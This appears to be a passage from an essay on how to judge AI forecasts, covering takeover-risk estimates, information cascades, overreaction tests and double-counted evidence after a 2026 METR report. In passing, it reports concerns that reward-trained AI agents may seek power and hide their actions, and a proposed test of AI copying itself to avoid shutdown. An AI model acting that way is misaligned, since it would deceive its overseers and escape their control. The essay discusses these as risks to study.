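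The one-year figures of 4% and 10% are closer than they look, since 4% is nearer by ratio to 10% than to 1%. The headline of *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) presents a rough comparison as an estimate. If Christiano did move from 4% to 10%, the likelihood ratio was about 2.7, which a few pieces of good evidence can justify. He had also warned in 2023 that his answers to such questions varied from day to day, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

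Some of his reasons concern how soon dangerous AI will arrive. He thinks AI may soon do all of AI research. These systems could then build better ones, which could build better ones still, and six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. His view had changed partly because of METR's report and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to Constantin.

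The rest concern the danger. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which may teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show this is more than a theory. He also thinks the companies' security is too weak. Intruders he called extremely unsophisticated had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival country could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

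Christiano's full-speed figures also show how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be. If it has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and a takeover within that year requires it, a takeover risk above 10% means the risk given arrival is above 30%. A reader who accepts his timing but puts the risk given arrival at only 3% should put the one-year risk at 1%. Someone who has already revised their timelines after METR's report should not revise them again because Christiano revised his, since he relied partly on the same report. His view of the danger is more independent evidence.

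### Good forecasts of AI, no verdict on the risk

It would help if the people who forecast AI progress best also agreed about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

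| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they may amount to a single surprise, with a combined ratio of perhaps 2 to 4 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be a strong reason to prefer that view, but it treats the results as independent.

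The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters when technology progressed more slowly than expected. The experts had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

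The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The results are a reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did in 2022, but they are little help in choosing between a 1% and a 20% estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the two camps spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

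Few participants changed their estimates much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the discussions weren't the reason for their changes.

The camps agreed about arrival. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important areas. Dividing each group's risk by its arrival probability gives a rough figure for the danger:

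sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.13%

worried group: 20% ÷ 88% ≈ 23%

The two groups disagreed only about the danger, and their estimates of it differed by a factor of about 170. Faster AI progress could do little to settle this, because both groups already expected very capable AI this century. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects accounted for little of the groups' disagreement.

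The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

An invented example shows why a good question can do so little to settle a disagreement. Suppose the sceptic gives such a finding a 10% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 1% if it came. The worried person gives it a 60% chance, and would move from 20% to 25% if it came and to 12.5% if it didn't. If the finding comes, the gap between them grows from about 20 points to 24, because the sceptic starts so low that even an eightfold increase adds less than one percentage point. If it doesn't, the gap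 shrinks to about 12 points, almost entirely because the worried person has become less worried. Measured as a ratio, however, the disagreement narrows when the finding comes, from about 170-fold to 25-fold.

The camps also wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about whether research on controlling AI was succeeding, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and benchmark results don't test either starting point.

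The two sides' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Evidence that this change would come within decades might therefore change the sceptics' estimates a lot, even though evidence only that AI was capable would not.

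Another highly informative question for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

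## How to tell evidence from a change in community attention

Both camps in the 2023 debate wanted to know whether their own peers would change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers know something they don't. But if everyone in a group looks to their peers, a few early changes of mind can spread through the group without anyone learning anything new about the technology.

*Community attention* is how much a group discusses, funds and studies a risk. Attention to a risk often rises with its probability, because alarming evidence gets people talking. But attention can also change without a matching change in probability, as it did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940.

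### Ten opinions from two pieces of evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can agree on something that most of their evidence contradicts. In its model, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people decided but not why. An *information cascade* begins when it becomes rational to ignore your own evidence and copy the people before you.

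Suppose ten forecasters announce in turn whether they expect a feared technology to arrive by 2050, each starting from even odds. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Anyone left at even odds tosses a coin. Ana and Ben, who speak first, have evidence for arrival. Chloe and the seven after her have evidence against it.

| Forecaster | Own evidence | Chance of arrival, from earlier announcements | Chance after adding own evidence | Announcement |
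|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | For | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| Ben | For | 70% | 84% | Yes |
| Chloe | Against | 75% | 57% | Yes |
| Each of the other seven | Against | 75% | 57% | Yes |

Chloe can't be sure that Ben had evidence for arrival, because he might have said "yes" after a coin toss. The two announcements therefore bring her to 75% rather than 84%, but they still outweigh her own evidence. She would have said "yes" whatever her evidence was, so the next forecaster learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice.

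A listener who treated the ten announcements as ten separate pieces of evidence would put the chance of arrival at 99.98%. Someone who has heard only the announcements should put it at 75%. If the forecasters had pooled their evidence, with two pieces for and eight against, they would have put the chance at 0.6%.

I chose an unlucky sequence, but wrong cascades are common in the model. When private evidence is 70% accurate, about one cascade in four is wrong. Cascades also start quickly. Even if each person's evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that ten people avoid a cascade is under 0.1%.

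A cascade can start when listeners hear only "yes" or "no" from forecasters. If the forecasters announced probabilities, a listener could work back from each number to the evidence behind it, and no cascade would start. Publishing an estimate with its reasons is therefore much safer than repeating that "timelines are short".

Bikhchandani and colleagues also explain why this kind of agreement can suddenly collapse. A cascade rests on very little evidence, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. A big swing in a community's opinion therefore doesn't prove that the news that caused it was strong evidence.

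### When talk makes a risk seem likely

People tend to judge how probable something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this effect can reinforce itself. As more people discuss a risk, examples come to mind more easily, the risk seems more plausible, and still more people discuss it.

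People join this *availability cascade* for two reasons. Some lack information and assume that others have it. Others express the belief, whether or not they hold it, to win approval or avoid criticism. Campaigners also try to start cascades. Environmental groups draw attention to disasters such as Chernobyl to support tighter rules, and companies publicise huge court awards to support limits on lawsuits.

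A cascade can stay within a small group, such as AI forecasters who read the same blogs and comment on one another's drafts. It can also make people less worried. Chris Phoenix said that scientists who worked on molecular factories risked their careers. If so, some chemists who took the idea seriously may have kept quiet, and their silence would have made the idea look less plausible to others.

An anonymous survey can detect when people repeat a belief only for approval, because they would probably answer differently in private, but not when they sincerely hold a belief they copied from others.

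### Counting opinions and counting heads

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 20% chance of being true, then reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The reader's estimate should rise to 43%. Two experts then announce that the same report has changed their minds. If the reader treats each announcement as new evidence with a ratio of 3, the estimate rises to 87%. But the estimate should stay at 43% if the experts had nothing else to go on and the reader understood the report as well as they did.

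However, experts usually add some information. METR's report on Anthropic was hard to interpret, so a good researcher's reading of it is useful. If each expert's judgement warranted a ratio of 1.3, the reader's final estimate should be 56%.

Recent events had already shortened Häggström's timelines when Paul Christiano's interview with Patel added "further fuel" (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström, 2026). Häggström points out that Christiano is one of the most respected and qualified researchers in AI safety. But Christiano had relied partly on METR's report, so someone who revises their estimate fully in response to the report, Christiano's view and Häggström's view counts some of the same evidence three times.

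A group's average estimate can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people put a risk at 5% on average. News coverage then attracts 50 new members, whose average is 20%. The group's average is now 10%, so a survey would seem to show that worry had doubled. Researchers can rule this out by asking the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its panel on AI's likely impact.

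### A test for moving too much

Attention comes and goes, so estimates that follow it will probably swing more than the evidence justifies. Augenblick and Rabin developed a test for such swings that doesn't require knowing the right estimate.

They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding the squares. For a sound reasoner:

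expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

This follows from the rule that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's. If the probability is p today and q tomorrow, the average of q is p, so:

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p² = average of (q − p)²

For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 25% × 75%.

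Now suppose someone's estimate of a catastrophe goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, and then to 40%:

movement = 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.17

A sound reasoner who starts at 10% has an expected total movement of at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, however many times they revise. This person has moved nearly twice that much and is less certain than at the start.

But we can conclude little from one path, because the rule is about averages. If movement averages 0.09, it can still be 0.17 or more up to 53% of the time. Using only this limit on the average, we would need to see a movement of 1.8, or twenty swings between 10% and 40%, to be 95% confident that one person's updating was unsound. Better calculations lower that threshold, but few people revise their estimates often enough to reach it.

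A set of forecasts provides much more evidence than a single one. If the same person starts at 10% on a hundred unrelated questions and follows each until the answer is known, the average movement should be close to 0.09. An average of 0.17 would be strong evidence of overreaction. The questions must be unrelated because a hundred people forecasting the same AI catastrophe react to the same news, so their forecasts provide little more information than one person's. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before using the simplest version of the test. That takes about 33 settled questions that started at 10%.

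When applied to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, the test showed that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. This seemed to be a lasting habit, since people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who forecast most often. Prices on Betfair, a large betting market, moved only about 5% too much across nearly 300,000 sporting events.

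Researchers could use this test to check AI forecasters on questions that settle within a year, such as those about benchmark scores. Someone who overreacts on those questions may well overreact about catastrophe too, although the two kinds of question are very different. The test can't show whether people overreacted to evidence or to talk, and it has little power to detect a bad starting estimate.

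It also needs probabilities, which must stay between 0% and 100%, rather than dates. Dates have no such limits, so a sound reasoner's expected date of arrival can move back and forth by almost any amount. The AI Futures Project moved its median dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is not by itself a sign of bad reasoning.

### Five practical checks

Few people have a record of even thirty settled forecasts. These simpler checks work for a single revision:

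| Check | Problem it can reveal | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name the new evidence and its likelihood ratio | A revision with no evidence behind it | Reasons that people invent afterwards |
| Follow the same people over time | Newcomers changing the average | People copying one another |
| Trace opinions to their sources | Many people relying on one report | Influences that nobody mentions |
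| Compare outsiders | A cascade within one community | News that misleads everyone |
| Write conditional forecasts first | Moving the goalposts | Surprises that nobody asked about |

Conditional forecasts limit the influence of attention most, because people write them before the excitement starts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar example from company policy. In July 2026 Anthropic defined a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. AI progress had to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI had to be a plausible cause. After METR's report came out in November, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Others may disagree with that judgement, but Anthropic could not have chosen its definition to fit a report that came out later.

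Ordinary predictions are useful too if they are precise. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many numbers that readers could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on those measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. Both figures are evidence that AI moved more slowly than the scenario predicted over the period they covered, and they remained so after opinion swung the other way in November.

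### Who relied on what in November 2026

Within two weeks of METR's report on 5 November, several well-known forecasters announced shorter timelines, and readers could easily have thought that evidence was coming from many separate sources.

Lifland and colleagues called METR's report "the single biggest source" of their revision on 10 November. Cotra had published an analysis of the same report four days earlier, after receiving comments from Lifland and Kokotajlo. She works at METR but had no part in the report and hadn't seen the evidence removed from it. Cotra and Lifland's group interpreted the same facts separately, but they talk to each other.

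Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, drew on more sources. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes a change of mind over three months, so it began well before METR's report. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

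Patel's essay cites METR, but it also cites figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September. Over the summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to over $7,000. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

AI's recent successes in mathematics also played a large part. These results are better evidence than the companies' figures in one respect, because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company, but they are less direct evidence about AI research. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. He replies that AI companies mainly need methods that work and care much less about theory. His reply is fair, but a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new training method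 may take weeks and far more computing power.

Patel also had help with the essay from Thomas Larsen, who had worked with Kokotajlo and colleagues on *AI 2027*. This is a reason not to treat Patel and the AI Futures Project as having reached the same view independently, though it doesn't make the evidence any weaker.

| Forecaster | New view | Reliance on METR's report | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
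| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 | Heavy | Staff's own reports, Anthropic's figures on automation |
| Cotra | Anthropic has crossed its threshold | Heavy | Anthropic's policy and public filing |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Partial | Company figures, mathematics |
| Christiano | A higher risk of losing control soon | Partial | Mathematics, security failures |
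| Häggström | Huge changes may be months away | Partly through Christiano | Other recent events |

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel's forecasters may have found something that everyone else missed, but the timing makes it more likely that they were responding to much of the same news. A reader who knows the new date but not the reasons for it should give it little extra weight.

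The evidence behind these revisions falls into three fairly separate groups: what METR and Anthropic reported from inside Anthropic, what OpenAI reported about itself, and the mathematics. Todd's review of forecasts that had been too slow adds some evidence from before METR's report.

Suppose a reader in August gave a superhuman AI researcher a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The reader assigns likelihood ratios of 1.5 to the mathematics, 1.3 to the OpenAI figures and 2 to the evidence from Anthropic. Their product, 3.9, raises the estimate to 49%. If the reader instead counted the five forecasters in the table as separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, the estimate would reach 89%.

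The reader should also have made part of this revision earlier. The mathematics and the OpenAI figures were public by October, and on their own they justified an estimate of 33%. Only the rise from 33% to 49% belonged in November. (For simplicity, this puts all the evidence from Anthropic in November, although the company had published some of it in September.) Mowshowitz complained that many people were late in this way. Someone who jumped from 20% to 49% after METR's report reached the right number, but the community's attention determined when they looked at the evidence.

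People still disagreed openly, which would not have happened in a complete cascade. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

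Real evidence therefore supported the November revisions, and some of it was unrelated to METR. But anyone who judged the amount of new evidence by how many people changed their minds would have greatly overestimated it.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' forecasts moved just as suddenly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares large surveys from 2022 and 2023 that both asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047.

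The median forecast moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, from 2060 to 2047, but the likelihood ratio behind that shift may be modest. If the median researcher in 2022 gave such machines the same chance of arriving in every year, a median of 2060 implies about a 37% chance by 2047. Raising that to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Both were evidence that language models were improving quickly, and could easily justify a ratio of 1.7. They also drew much more attention to AI, so we can't tell from the timing whether the evidence or the attention caused the shift. The 2023 survey also invited researchers from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, so some of the shift could have come from asking different people.

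The wording of the question matters even more than the year. In 2023, researchers' median estimate for when machines would be able to do every human *occupation* was 2116, 69 years later than their estimate for every *task*. The answers should have been close, because an occupation consists of tasks and both questions asked what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attribute part of the gap to the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. Even for a single definition, framing the question differently can move the median by ten to fifteen years.

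The effect of question wording doesn't explain the shift, because the surveys used the same wording in both years, and the date for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years. A change in answers to identical questions can still be informative even if wording makes the estimated dates unreliable. But people whose answers depend so much on wording probably don't have firm beliefs about the date, and a year of excited headlines could easily change them.

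Sarma and colleagues find it more persuasive that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They call these methods independent, which seems too generous. Researchers who answer surveys and people who bet on AI use the same products and read the same forecasts, including those based on computing power. The agreement shows that different methods lead to similar interpretations of largely the same news.

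### What bond markets can add

Investors outside the AI community offer another comparison, since they lose money if they follow a fashion that turns out to be wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up long-term interest rates. A simple version of the theory, for rates after inflation, is:

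interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + growth rate of consumption

If impatience is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. If investors expected 8% growth instead, the rate would be 9%. Long-term rates were far below 9%, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

In 2025 Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bonds reacted to major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, that means investors expected less growth than before, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Forecasters in the AI community mostly drew the opposite conclusion from the same releases.

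But the bond market is a noisy check. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would lower interest rates even if they expected AI to advance quickly. There were also few major releases in those two years, and interest rates react to many other kinds of news.

The same method could test the revisions of November 2026. Suppose investors had raised the chance of 8% growth from 10% to 30%. Expected growth would rise by 20% × 6 = 1.2 percentage points, and long-term rates would rise by about the same amount, which would be easy to detect. If rates barely moved in the weeks after 5 November, investors probably didn't share Patel's change of mind. A smaller change would be harder to interpret, partly because the US elections on 3 November could also have moved rates.

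Bond markets are much less useful for checking estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid, or roughly 0.25% a year. Even if every such catastrophe meant extinction and investors fully agreed with the experts, interest rates would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to see in bond prices.

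### When attention should change an estimate

Attention should sometimes count as evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and note that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as spread mistakes. Someone who knows little about a risk would often do worse by ignoring what informed people think.

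Suppose specialists who could work on anything start working on a particular risk. If they had a 60% chance of doing so when the risk is serious and a 40% chance when it isn't, their move has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The reader should apply that ratio once for the whole group, unless its members decided independently. Once the reader learns the specialists' reasons, the ratio should fall most of the way to 1, because their choice was evidence of those reasons, which the reader can now judge directly.

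Attention also matters to a forecast because it can make a technology arrive sooner by bringing in money and people. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 if governments fund it heavily and a 10% chance if they don't. If public excitement raises the chance of heavy funding from 20% to 60%, the probability of arrival rises from 14% to 22%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the science. The same excitement might also lead to funding for better defences, which would reduce the danger if the technology arrives.

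A community may be right to pay more attention to a risk that hasn't changed. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe stays at 4%, but a new tool lets a research programme remove a tenth of it instead of a hundredth. The programme now reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points rather than 0.04, and ten times as much effort might be worthwhile. Outsiders who saw researchers rush into the field could easily conclude that the danger had grown. Surveys could prevent this confusion by asking people how likely they think the catastrophe is, and separately how much another year of work would reduce that likelihood.
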